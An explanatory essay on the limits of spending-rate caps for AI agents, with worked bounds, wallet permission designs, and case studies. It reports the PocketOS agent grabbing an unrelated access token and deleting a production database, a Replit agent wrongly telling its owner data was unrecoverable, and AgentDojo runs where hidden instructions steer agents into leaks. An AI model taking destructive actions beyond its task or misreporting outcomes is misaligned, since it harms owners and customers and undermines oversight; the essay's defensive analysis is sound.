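# Harms that spending-rate limits cannot bound: irreversible single actions, thresholds and slow accumulation

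## What a spending-rate limit promises and what it leaves open

A spending-rate limit caps how much of a resource a person or program may use per unit of time, such as $500 a day or 60 requests a minute. Banks limit cash machine withdrawals this way, and network operators limit data traffic. More recently, companies have begun to apply such limits to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that act for their owner without asking about each step. An agent may buy goods, call paid online services, read private data or change records. Its owner has to decide how much of each resource to hand over, and when.

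An agent can receive a resource all at once or in instalments, an arrangement called a time-released grant. With instalments, an agent that goes wrong can waste only what it holds at that moment, plus whatever arrives before somebody notices and stops the instalments. The idea also works for things other than money. Apple, for example, limits how much it may learn from each user's device with a "privacy budget" that refills daily.

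A rate limit, strictly speaking, caps use per unit of time but not the total over all time. People also use "spending limit" for several other limits, which protect against different losses. A total limit, like the one on a $200 prepaid card, caps the sum over the whole life of a grant and does not refill. A per-action limit caps the size of any single action or requires separate approval for certain kinds of action, as when a bank calls a customer before releasing a large transfer. A grant can combine any of these limits.

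### Allowances, streams and buckets

Cryptocurrency wallets are useful examples of spending-rate limits because the companies behind them publish every parameter. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, offers a feature called Spend Permissions. The owner of a smart account (an account whose rules are enforced by a program on a blockchain) names a "spender" and signs a permission that lets the spender take money within set limits. Coinbase lists subscriptions, trading bots and payments by AI agents among the uses. The main parameters are an allowance, a period, a start and an end. The allowance is the most the spender can take in each period, and the count of what the spender has taken resets to zero when a new period begins.

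According to *Spend Permissions*, the technical reference for the program on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, the program records the amount spent in the current period but has no field for a lifetime total. The end date is therefore the only parameter that can cap the total, and developers can easily leave it out. One Coinbase software kit makes the end date optional and defaults to no expiration. Another interface requires an end time, but Coinbase's example value is 281,474,976,710,655 seconds, the largest number that fits in the field, or about 8.9 million years.

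Base's sample code for developers sets an allowance of one million token units per 30 days, with no end date. For USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar, that allowance is one dollar. The same page describes an AI agent that buys other digital tokens without further prompts to the user. There is no per-action limit below the allowance, so a developer who leaves out the payment amount gets the whole remaining allowance in one transfer. The owner can permanently revoke a permission at any time, but somebody has to think to do it.

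MetaMask, a widely used wallet, supports ERC-7715, a standard for how an application requests permission to spend from a wallet. MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* describes three types of permission. A fixed allowance, for example, lets the application spend 50 USDC in total and never resets. A periodic permission lets it spend 10 USDC each day. A stream releases 1 USDC at the start and another 0.1 USDC every second, up to a maximum of 2 USDC. All three examples expire after a week.

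According to MetaMask's *ERC-7715 permissions reference*, the stream's maximum is optional, and a developer who omits it gets no limit. The example stream reaches its maximum after ten seconds. Without one, it would keep releasing ten cents a second, or $8,640 a day, for a total of 1 + 0.1 × 604,800 = 60,481 USDC by the end of the week.

| Permission | What the documentation's example releases | Expiry in the example | Total limit | Most the example can release |
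|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, periodic | 1 USDC per 30 days, if the token is USDC | None set | Not available | Grows for as long as the permission lasts |
| MetaMask, periodic | 10 USDC per day | One week | Not available | 70 USDC |
| MetaMask, stream | 1 USDC, then 0.1 USDC per second | One week | Optional | 2 USDC, or 60,481 without the maximum |
| MetaMask, fixed | 50 USDC | One week | Built in | 50 USDC |

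Network engineers have an older device for the same job, the token bucket. Tokens enter a bucket at a steady rate, and any that arrive when it is full are lost. Each data packet needs tokens in proportion to its size. If the bucket holds enough, the packet goes out and uses them up; if not, the packet breaks the limit. A textbook chapter, *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, specifies the bucket with two numbers, the fill rate and the capacity. For an agent with a budget, one token can stand for one dollar. The fill rate is then r dollars a day, and the capacity is the burst allowance b, the most the agent can spend at once.

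### The bound on spending

Suppose an agent draws on a bucket with burst b and refill r. Pick any moment and let T days pass. At that moment the bucket holds at most b. Over the T days, at most rT flows in. The agent cannot spend money that was never in the bucket, so over those T days it spends at most

b + rT.

An agent can reach this figure exactly, so no smaller bound would be correct. To do so, it waits until the bucket is full, empties it at once, and then spends each dollar as it arrives.

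For the owner, the T that matters is the time it takes to notice a fault and revoke the grant. If a bucket holds $1,000 and refills at $1,000 a day, an owner who reliably catches problems within two days can lose at most $3,000. This promise is strong because it requires no understanding of the agent. It holds whether the agent is buggy, malicious or hijacked. The limit gives the owner time to respond, which is valuable enough that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has built a theoretical setting around having plenty of it.

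Without a fixed T, the limit does not bound total spending, because the term rT grows without end. A lower r only makes it grow more slowly. The wallets treat hitting the limit as routine. MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded*, a help page for developers whose transfer has failed, tells them to wait for the next period.

The bound also assumes that the price of an action is available to the meter before the action happens. This is true of a token transfer but less so of a call to a language model, because nobody knows the exact bill until the call finishes. In practice, spending can therefore exceed a limit on such calls by the cost of whatever calls are in progress.

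A resetting allowance is a looser limit than a bucket. An agent with an allowance of A dollars per period of P days can spend A in the last second of one period and A again in the first second of the next. Under MetaMask's example of 10 USDC a day, the agent can spend 20 USDC within about two seconds. A stretch of T days can overlap at most T/P periods, rounded up, plus one more, so spending stays below 2A + (A/P)T. A bucket with the same average rate and a burst of 2A guarantees the same bound.

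The doubling hardly matters for small daily allowances, but it does matter when the period is long. Limits of $30,000 a month and $1,000 a day allow the same average spending, but an owner could lose $60,000 overnight at the turn of the month under the monthly limit, compared with $2,000 under the daily one.

*ERC20PeriodTransferEnforcer*, the MetaMask program behind the periodic permission, cancels any unspent allowance when the period ends. If the allowance rolled over instead, the long-run ceiling would still be A for every period that has begun, but a single burst could be much larger. With full rollover, an agent limited to $1,000 a day that sits idle for a hundred days could make a single payment of $100,000. Unspent amounts already accrue in MetaMask's streams, so the example stream, without its maximum, could pay out 8,641 USDC at once after a day without spending. A token bucket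 allows some rollover, up to b.

Rollover also affects how easily an owner can notice an agent that is willing to wait many periods to reach a total. Suppose an agent with a daily allowance of $1,000 wants to take $100,000. If unspent money lapses, the agent has to spend its full allowance on a hundred separate days, and each payment gives the owner another chance to ask what it was for. If unspent money accumulates, the agent can spend nothing for a hundred days and then take the full amount at once. Forbidding rollover therefore does not lower the long-run ceiling, but it does force an agent approaching that ceiling to make many payments that the owner can review.

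### Two expensive loops

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026), a report from Google's security-consulting business, described the risks companies run when they deploy AI agents. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) recounts one of the report's cases, which involved no attacker. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions.

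*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a retelling by a company that runs its own agents, gives more detail. In this account, the agent was reconciling a ledger for a financial-services firm when it encountered a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction.

A rate limit would have prevented most of the bill. The figures imply at least four calls a second at about $3.33 each. With the $1,000 bucket, refilled at $1,000 a day, the agent would have emptied the bucket after 300 calls, a little over a minute into the loop, and could have afforded only a dozen more in the rest of the hour. It would have spent about $1,040 in that hour instead of $50,000, and only $2,000 even if nobody had looked for a full day. However, the limit has to act before each call. Churchill makes this point about dashboards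 and spending alerts, which would have reported the loss only after the money was gone.

A second loop cost almost as much but spent the money far more slowly. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a research system of four agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification in late 2025. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000. That averages about $4,300 a day, or $180 an hour, roughly 1/280 of the accounting agent's rate. If the spending was fairly even, a limit of $5,000 a day would never have triggered. The $1,000 bucket would have cut the bill to at most $12,000, but the loop would have kept using up each day's refill until a person intervened.

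Ye and Tan propose a budget that does not refill. An agent starts a task with a fixed amount of each resource (for example, 50 service calls and $5 of outside spending) and a fixed amount of time, and the task ends when any resource or the time runs out. They compared eight popular frameworks for building agents. All eight offered a cap on iterations, a timeout and at least partial rate limiting, but by their assessment none offered formal cost budgets.

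A small simulation by the security company Forcepoint supports the same point. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports that a research agent, fed a poisoned source that kept suggesting further topics, made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on search depth and an automatic cut-off, it made one call and spent two cents. Forcepoint chose the 500-call ceiling and the price for the demonstration, so the ratio between the two results means little, and the simulation does not separate the effects of the three controls. It does show that together they ended the run, whereas a rate limit would have spread the same 500 calls over more time.

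A limit's usefulness also depends on what it counts. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, notes in its 2026 list that each turn of a long conversation with a language model costs more than the last, because the model has to process everything that came before. By OWASP's figures, the cost per turn rises from about a tenth of a cent on the first turn to about 50 cents by turn 100. A limiter that counts only requests per minute would miss this roughly 500-fold increase, because the request rate stays the same.

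### When a bound on spending fails to bound the harm

That last problem is mild, since the owner can fix it by counting dollars instead of requests. More generally, though, a limit bounds the quantity it meters, while owners care about harm. An owner needs further assumptions to conclude that the limit also bounds harm.

If each dollar spent can do at most k dollars' worth of harm, and someone will step in after at most T days, the total harm is at most k(b + rT). This bound works for the accounting agent's cloud bill, where k is one because the harm is the spending. It does not work for the disrupted transactions. According to Churchill, the agent had permission to write directly to the firm's billing databases. A cap on cloud charges would still have left it about 300 calls in which to do so, and the owner cannot tell from the price of a call how much damage a bad write can do.

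The bound on harm fails under three conditions.

**A single permitted action does most of the damage.** An instruction to delete a database or an email that gives away a trade secret may cost a fraction of a cent. No reasonable k covers such actions, and a slower refill does not help, because the first one already fits inside the burst. This condition matters most when the action is irreversible, meaning that those it harms cannot fully undo its effects. If they can restore most of what they lost, the relevant figure is the residual loss, which is what remains after every refund and repair. A per-action limit addresses this condition directly, but a total limit usually does not, because any total large enough for useful work will cover the price of one disastrous command.

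**The harm arrives at a threshold.** Some harms are absent or small until a cumulative total is reached, and then they are large. Suppose a farm draws water from a town's reservoir and never exceeds its daily quota. The town's taps run normally for months, then run dry when the water drops below the intake pipe. T is usually chosen on the assumption that somebody will respond when things start to go wrong, but here nobody sees a problem until the disaster has happened. The slow pace still helps, but only if the owner watches the running total and knows roughly where the threshold lies.

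**Nobody ends the grant.** Harm may be proportional to spending, with no threshold, and each day's loss may be tolerable, but the total still exceeds any amount the owner names if T is long enough. The wallets are open to this problem because they have no end dates. It is also the easiest condition to fix, with an expiry date or a total limit, provided that nobody renews the grant out of habit.

A threshold and an open-ended grant often occur together, but they are separate problems. An agent with the $1,000 bucket can reach a $3,000 threshold in two days, whether or not its grant expires. With an open-ended grant, an agent that wastes $1,000 a day for a decade costs its owner $3.65 million without crossing any threshold.

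### How long until the danger point

A worked example puts numbers on the combination. A small firm gives a purchasing agent $1,000 a day with a burst of $1,000. The agent is subtly faulty, or dishonest, and everything it spends is wasted. The firm can absorb a good deal of this, but at a cumulative loss of $250,000 it can no longer pay its staff. Call the danger point K. The agent reaches it when b + rT = K, so

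T = (K − b)/r = (250,000 − 1,000)/1,000 = 249 days.

The agent never breaks its limit in those 249 days. If the firm halves the refill to $500 a day, it reaches the danger point on day 498 instead. To stay safe for ten years through the rate alone, the firm would have to cut the refill to about $68 a day, which may leave the agent of little use for purchasing. Doubling the horizon halves the safe rate. With the original rate unchanged, an expiry after 90 days caps the loss at $91,000, and a total limit of $200,000 keeps the firm below the danger point however long the grant lasts.

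So far the losses have only added up. In many real cases the accumulated stock, the running total of what the agent has taken or damaged, also shrinks by itself or through repair. Suppose that the firm's accounts department claws back 1% of the outstanding losses each day through refunds and returns. Let d stand for that daily share and S for the stock. Each day r comes in and dS goes out. When the stock is small, the inflow wins and the stock grows. As it grows, the outflow grows with it, until the two are equal:

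r = dS, so S = r/d.

With r at $1,000 and d at 0.01, the stock levels off at $100,000. If the agent spends its full burst on the first day and $1,000 on each day after that, the stock after n days is 100,000 − 99,000 × 0.99ⁿ. On day 249, when the firm without refunds is ruined, the firm with refunds has about $91,900 outstanding. An agent that keeps its bucket full until late and then empties it can push the stock up by one further burst, to about $101,000. Over any horizon, the stock stays far below $250,000. A plain rate limit therefore bounds the harm for a stock that decays fast enough, even with no expiry and no total limit.

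"Fast enough" means that the highest level the agent can reach, r/d + b, stays below K. For the firm, d must therefore be above r/(K − b), or about 0.4% a day. A lower d only delays reaching the danger point. At 0.2% a day, the stock would rise toward $500,000 and pass the danger point after about 345 days instead of 249.

The decay also has to be proportional to the stock. An accounts department that can process at most $500 of refunds a day removes the same amount whether the outstanding losses are $5,000 or $200,000. The stock then rises by $500 a day without levelling off, and the firm fails on day 498, just as it would if it had halved the refill.

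Whether a stock decays depends on what the agent has accumulated. A stolen password loses its value when the user changes it, but a stolen date of birth keeps its value for life. For a stock of stolen birth dates, d is therefore zero and r/d sets no ceiling.

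## Two irreversible actions by AI agents in 2026: a deleted database and an emptied wallet

The faulty purchasing agent in the last example took 249 days to ruin its firm. In February and April 2026, two real agents each did damage in a single action. One gave away a cryptocurrency holding worth several hundred thousand dollars on paper. The other deleted the database that a small company's customers depended on. Both actions looked irreversible at the time. An ordinary spending limit would have stopped the first but not the second.

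### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of the company's data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), a long post on X. The company wrote code with Cursor, an AI coding tool that was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

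On 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch (a login detail that did not fit) and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is roughly a virtual disk. It needed access to Railway to do that, so it searched for an access token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every kind of operation.

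The agent then sent Railway a single volumeDelete command with the volume's ID, and Railway ran it without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which contained live customer data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote what he calls a confession, saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A language model's explanation of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, though this one fits the sequence of events. The agent also quoted a standing instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the instruction, read literally, may not have covered a cloud provider's disks.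 Crane thinks such instructions are advisory anyway and that enforcement has to be built into the systems an agent calls.

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that the set-up screens did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token had the widest scope available, but a narrower one might not have helped much. Project tokens restrict where a program can act, and a token for managing customers' web domains probably has to reach production. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but could not delete disks anywhere.

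People make the same mistake without an agent. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer's post on Railway's support forum, describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer tried to fix this with the same volumeDelete command and deleted the volume that held the production data.

### Trying each limit on the deletion

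Neither a limit on spending rate nor a limit on total spending, however low, would have prevented the deletion, because it cost no money.

A limit on calls could at least have counted the deletion. But any cap Railway set on how often each token could delete volumes would have had to allow at least one deletion, unless it banned them entirely, and one was enough to take PocketOS offline, however slowly the allowance refilled.

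Such a cap would protect only the second and later volumes. That has some value, since Abdelwahab says the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and an agent stuck in a loop might have deleted all of it. But protecting the first volume would require a burst of zero, which amounts to a ban on deletion.

Crane complained, among other things, that Railway had no rate limit or "cooldown" for destructive operations. A cooldown that sets a minimum gap between deletions is a rate limit, and it would have let the first deletion through. A cooldown could also be a delay between the request and the deletion, which would easily have saved the database because Crane noticed fast. By his account, he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

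Railway already had a delay of the second kind. A customer who deleted a volume in the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, and another engineering post by Abdelwahab includes code for a deletion function that can act immediately or after a delay. The older programming route that the agent used skipped the delay. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to that route and to the deletion of backups. A delay works only if it applies to every route to deletion and somebody notices the deletion in time. Forty-eight hours is ample for a live booking system but may be too short for an archive that nobody opens for months.

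Expiry dates help less reliably. Abdelwahab describes the token as long-lived, and the request would have failed if the token had expired before 24 April. An expiry date reduces the number of days on which an agent can do something disastrous, but not the damage it can do while the token still works.

That leaves a per-action limit, which would require separate approval for every deletion. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His examples include a text message or an email to the owner, which would meet that standard if the agent cannot read the owner's messages. He also suggests making the caller type the volume's name, but an agent that can look up a volume's identification number can do that by itself.

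### How much PocketOS lost

On the Saturday, Crane restored the system from the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. He believed that all the data since then was gone for good. People were arriving at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

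In early news coverage, Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, recorded "significant data loss" on 27 April.

By then Railway had restored the data, or very nearly. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane had announced the recovery on the Sunday. Crane and Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, both said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of their making contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again. Crane's agreement is the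 better reason to believe this, because Railway had an obvious interest in saying so, while Crane, who had announced the day before that he had contacted lawyers, had much less.

The repair took 30 minutes once Cooper had stepped in, but the disruption lasted much longer. Crane had reached Cooper publicly soon after the deletion and quoted his reply, yet more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

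Recovery was possible because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had also made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen, so Crane had reason to believe they were gone, though they were not. The remaining harm was a weekend of disruption and a great deal of manual work, some of which Crane presumably had to redo when three months of real records were restored alongside the reconstructed ones.

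Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on more than the command. If Railway had kept no copy elsewhere, the same request would have destroyed the data permanently. If the request had gone through the dashboard, Crane could have cancelled it. A case from the following month comes close to a controlled comparison. In danniel-porto (2026), *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a Railway customer with no backups reported that Railway's own agent, when asked why a database had crashed, suspected a corrupted volume, deleted it and created a new one. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded". Railway's agent only prepares such changes for the user to review, and this user had never applied them. The customer lost nothing, even though the agent's judgement was about as bad as the PocketOS agent's.

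Owners can also be mistaken about whether a loss is reversible. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) reports that in July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but saved checkpoints reversed the deletion. In another case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show could not air.

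PocketOS was also lucky that Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days and that the chief executive took an interest, because the repair began only after he did. An owner deciding how much authority to give an agent can't count on wide publicity or a chief executive's interest.

### Lobstar Wilde gives away its holdings

Devvret Rishi, an executive at the data-security company Rubrik, told IT Brew that agents' mistakes are harder to undo when they involve one-way transactions or reach outside the owner's systems. Two months before the PocketOS deletion, a trading agent named Lobstar Wilde made a mistake that did both.

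Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent. On 20 February 2026, he announced that he had given it a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The goal was to reach $1 million. He also gave it an account on X, trading tools, and files for its personality and long-term notes. Pash wrote that developers should shape an agent's motivations and avoid telling it what not to do.

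Strangers soon created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose appeal is mainly a joke, and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. They assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of LOBSTAR, usually with an insult, to people who asked for help.

On Sunday 22 February, a user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent meant to send about 52,439 LOBSTAR but sent all 52,439,283 it held. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) puts the error at a factor of a thousand. Nobody can recall a transfer on a blockchain, a risk that OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) also notes. The recipient could have sent the coins back, but he sold them within about fifteen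 minutes.

Published values for the transfer differ widely. SolanaFloor and the OECD entry give $441,000, a news report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC gives $450,000, and Sikder and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog give about $250,000. These are all paper values, the number of coins multiplied by some recent price. The implied prices range from roughly half a cent to nine-tenths of a cent per coin, and the price of a memecoin a few days old can easily move that much.

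The recipient got only about $40,000 for the coins, which is 9% of SolanaFloor's figure and 16% of the lower one. Trying to sell 5% of a coin's entire supply in fifteen minutes drives the price down, and Pash would have had the same problem if he had sold in a hurry. But publicity then pushed LOBSTAR up, and by the time SolanaFloor wrote its article the same coins were worth almost $550,000 on paper. A sensible estimate of the loss depends on when and how slowly Pash would have sold. He had paid nothing for the coins, which may also matter to him.

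The intended gift is uncertain too. The agent later posted that it had tried to send $4. SolanaFloor puts the intended amount at $300 to $320, which is about what 4 SOL was worth. At the published prices, 52,439 LOBSTAR was worth between $250 and $450, so the agent seems to have meant 4 SOL when it wrote "$4".

SolanaFloor summarises Pash's technical explanation. The agent's session crashed because the name of one of its tools exceeded a character limit, and the crash prevented the software from saving the agent's working memory. After the restart, the agent still had its personality files and long-term notes, but no record of how much LOBSTAR it held or where the coins had come from. It bought a small amount to give away and checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million coins there for the new purchase and sent them all.

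This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain the thousandfold error. If the agent had mistaken its whole balance for a purchase, there is no reason for the balance to be almost exactly a thousand times the intended gift. A misplaced decimal point would produce that ratio. The ratio would also appear if an observer had worked out the intended gift by dividing the amount sent by a thousand. Either way, the agent was wrong about a quantity, and its tool could move the full quantity in one step.

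The report carried by MEXC noted a 32% jump in the coin's price and speculation that somebody had staged the transfer to promote it. HODL FM, another cryptocurrency site, pointed out that the agent's name alludes to Oscar Wilde, whose story "The Model Millionaire" is about a gift to a supposed beggar, but it found no public confirmation that the transfer was staged. The publicity was profitable, because trading in LOBSTAR generates fees for the agent's wallet, whose balance reportedly climbed above $300,000 even after the transfer. The blockchain records that the coins moved and that the recipient sold them, but not anyone's motive. The motive makes little difference when judging limits, because a limit on transfer size would block a large transfer whether the sender was confused or staging it.

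### Countable and uncountable harm

A spending limit would have handled this case well. If the wallet had enforced the $1,000 bucket from the earlier examples, it would have allowed a gift of about $300 and rejected the actual transfer, which was at least 250 times the burst even at the lowest valuation. If the agent had then retried with smaller amounts, it could have given away $1,000 immediately and another $1,000 for each day that Pash didn't notice.

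The transfer was irreversible, but a plain rate limit would still have bounded the loss. Such a limit works when the harm grows with the quantity it counts, even if the action can't be undone. Giving away twice as many coins is roughly twice as bad, so a cap on coins or dollars also caps the damage. But the PocketOS deletion required no spending, and a call counter would have recorded it as one request, the same as a request to rename something.

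Whether a cap limits the loss depends on its unit. A cap of one transfer a day would have let Lobstar Wilde send its full holding, since it needed only one transfer. A cap in dollars requires a price, which for a new and thinly traded coin may be out of date, easy to manipulate or missing. A cap in coins requires no price. At 100,000 LOBSTAR a day, the agent could have lost about 0.2% of the holding in a day, or roughly $840 at SolanaFloor's valuation. But LOBSTAR did not exist when Pash set up the wallet, so he could not have chosen a cap for it then. He would have needed a default rule, such as one barring the agent from sending any currency he had not listed.

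The wallet also has to enforce the cap. According to Pash, the agent had lost track of its own balance, and a spending rule in its notes would have relied on the same faulty arithmetic.

| Limit | PocketOS deletion | Lobstar Wilde transfer |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a day with a $1,000 burst | No effect | Blocks it |
| One call or transfer a day | Allows it | Allows it |
| Total limit of $10,000 | No effect | Blocks it |
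| Expiry date | Blocks it only if already past | Blocks it only if already past |
| Owner's approval for deletions and for transfers over $1,000 | Blocks it unless the owner agrees | Blocks it unless the owner agrees |
| 48-hour delay before the action takes effect | Owner can cancel | Owner can cancel |

Contrary to what the table might suggest, the wallet loss, which a simple cap could have limited, was the permanent one, because the coins had passed to a stranger. PocketOS recovered its deleted data, which no cap could have protected, because a third party happened to hold a copy.

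An action that weakens the spending limit itself, such as raising the cap or creating a second wallet permission, is like the database deletion in that it doesn't count toward the limit.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), released four days before the Lobstar Wilde transfer, gives one of the few measurements of how common irreversible actions are. Researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which outside developers use its models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then classified each call using the conversation up to that point. About 0.8% of the calls, or one in 125, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer.

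Anthropic mostly acknowledges the method's weaknesses. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they could check Claude's labels only against internal data. They could not link separate calls into a session, and they often could not tell real work from tests. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security evaluations with nothing at stake.

In the PocketOS case, whether the deletion was irreversible depended on copies at another site, and neither the agent nor Crane knew that these would save the data. No classifier could have determined this from the conversation. Classifiers can overestimate the harm of a deletion for this reason, but they can also underestimate it, because a disastrous command may look routine in the conversation if the agent believes it is deleting test data.

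The sample also overrepresents agents that work in many small steps. A coding agent that edits a file 200 times contributes 200 calls, while an agent that makes one bank transfer contributes only a few. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and developers can usually undo an edit to code. The share of irreversible actions could therefore be much higher for an agent that handles payments or correspondence, and the overall share may rise as companies use agents for more of that work.

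The share also doesn't measure damage. Most emails to customers are irreversible but harmless, while PocketOS lost a weekend to a deletion that was eventually reversed. In a million actions, 0.8% could be 8,000 trivial emails, or 7,999 trivial emails and one action that destroys a company. Anthropic itself notes that a single error can have significant consequences, and the chance of such an error grows with the number of actions an agent takes.

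The low share is more encouraging for anyone designing approvals. Anthropic opposes rules that require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. Its data on Claude Code, its coding agent, suggests that people tend to stop approving every action as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

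Monitoring works for the slow loops in the previous section, where an owner who steps in after an hour saves most of the money. It helps much less against a single command that finishes in nine seconds. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would cover that gap without interrupting the owner often. If the 0.8% figure held for a particular agent, one that takes 500 actions a day would need its owner's approval for about four of them.

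However, the system that receives the command would have to do the asking. According to its own later explanation, the PocketOS agent assumed it was deleting test data. If its owner had relied on the agent to identify irreversible actions, it might well have missed this one.

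## Why a low rate of harmful steps can hide one disastrous step

The system that receives an agent's commands can also check them automatically. Developers can choose how cautious this check, or gate, should be by trying several levels of caution on past runs and counting how much harm each lets through. The result depends heavily on how they count the harm. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) tuned one gate to the share of an agent's steps that did harm and others to whether a task suffered any harm. The step-tuned gate kept the share of harmful steps within its limit, yet in three of the four reported settings harm occurred in as many tasks as with no gate.

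### Tuning a gate on recorded runs

The runs came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives an agent an innocent task and may hide an attacker's instructions in the text the agent's tools return. An agent that obeys those instructions might send private data to a stranger or move money. Yu and colleagues used 984 recorded runs from each of two open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. Both models have about 14 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. No gate operated during the recording.

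Each run has a record of harms in five categories: leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions and security events. An event is recorded when the agent has read an attacker's instruction and a matching tool call then succeeds. A leak also counts if a marker planted in private data appears in an outgoing message or payment. Reading private data does not count, nor does proposing an action that the gate blocks. Entries remain even if the harm is later repaired. Harm was recorded in 130 of the Qwen2.5 runs and 221 of the Qwen3 runs.

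Before each action, the gate uses a simple formula to add up warning signs, such as a payment or an external message, into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the gate stops the run and hands control to a person or a sandbox. Replaying a recorded run shows where each threshold would have stopped it and what harm would have happened by then.

To choose the threshold, the researchers set a budget α, such as 5%, and took half of the runs, n = 492. If Lᵢ is the loss in run i, they picked the highest threshold for which

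(1 + L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 is a safety margin, equivalent to one more run with the worst possible loss. They then measured the harm on the other 492 runs and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

For a task-tuned gate, L is 1 if the run does any harm before it stops and 0 otherwise. For the step-tuned gate, they divided that 1 by the number of actions the gate allowed, so a harmful run of five actions counts as 0.2. (This share can fall if the agent carries on harmlessly after the harm, so the tuning used the highest share the run would have had at the chosen threshold or any stricter one.)

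| Model | Budget | Harmful steps with step-tuned gate | Harmed tasks with step-tuned gate | Harmed tasks with no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

Even in the exception, Qwen3 at 5%, the share of tasks in which harm occurred was three times the budget's figure. This did not require long runs. The share of harmed tasks is about five times the share of harmful steps, which implies that a typical harmful run had only about five actions.

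The task-tuned gates kept average harm per task within budget. With a 5% budget, the version G-CARB is named after allowed harm in 3.5% of Qwen2.5's tasks and 4.1% of Qwen3's. But the gate stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 runs, and the share of tasks completed without a handover fell from 44% to about 17%. It stopped 99% of the Qwen3 runs, so that model did almost no useful work.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the counting method, because the step-tuned gate scored only the proposed action while the task-tuned gates also used earlier steps. Still, the counting method probably explains most of the difference. Only 2.7% of Qwen2.5's steps were harmful even with essentially every harmful action going through, so a gate could meet a 5% or 10% budget while blocking almost nothing.

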